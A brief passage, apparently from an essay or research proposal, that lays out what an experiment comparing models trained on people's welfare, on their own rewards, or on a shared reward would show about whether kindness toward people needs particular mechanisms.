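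If premise 3 is right, only the models trained on people's welfare should make sacrifices for a person. If the models trained on their own rewards also made sacrifices, and larger ones when the person's need was greater, that would be evidence that kindness can arise without the mechanisms. If the models with a shared reward helped copies but not people, a mechanism would have been present without benefiting people.
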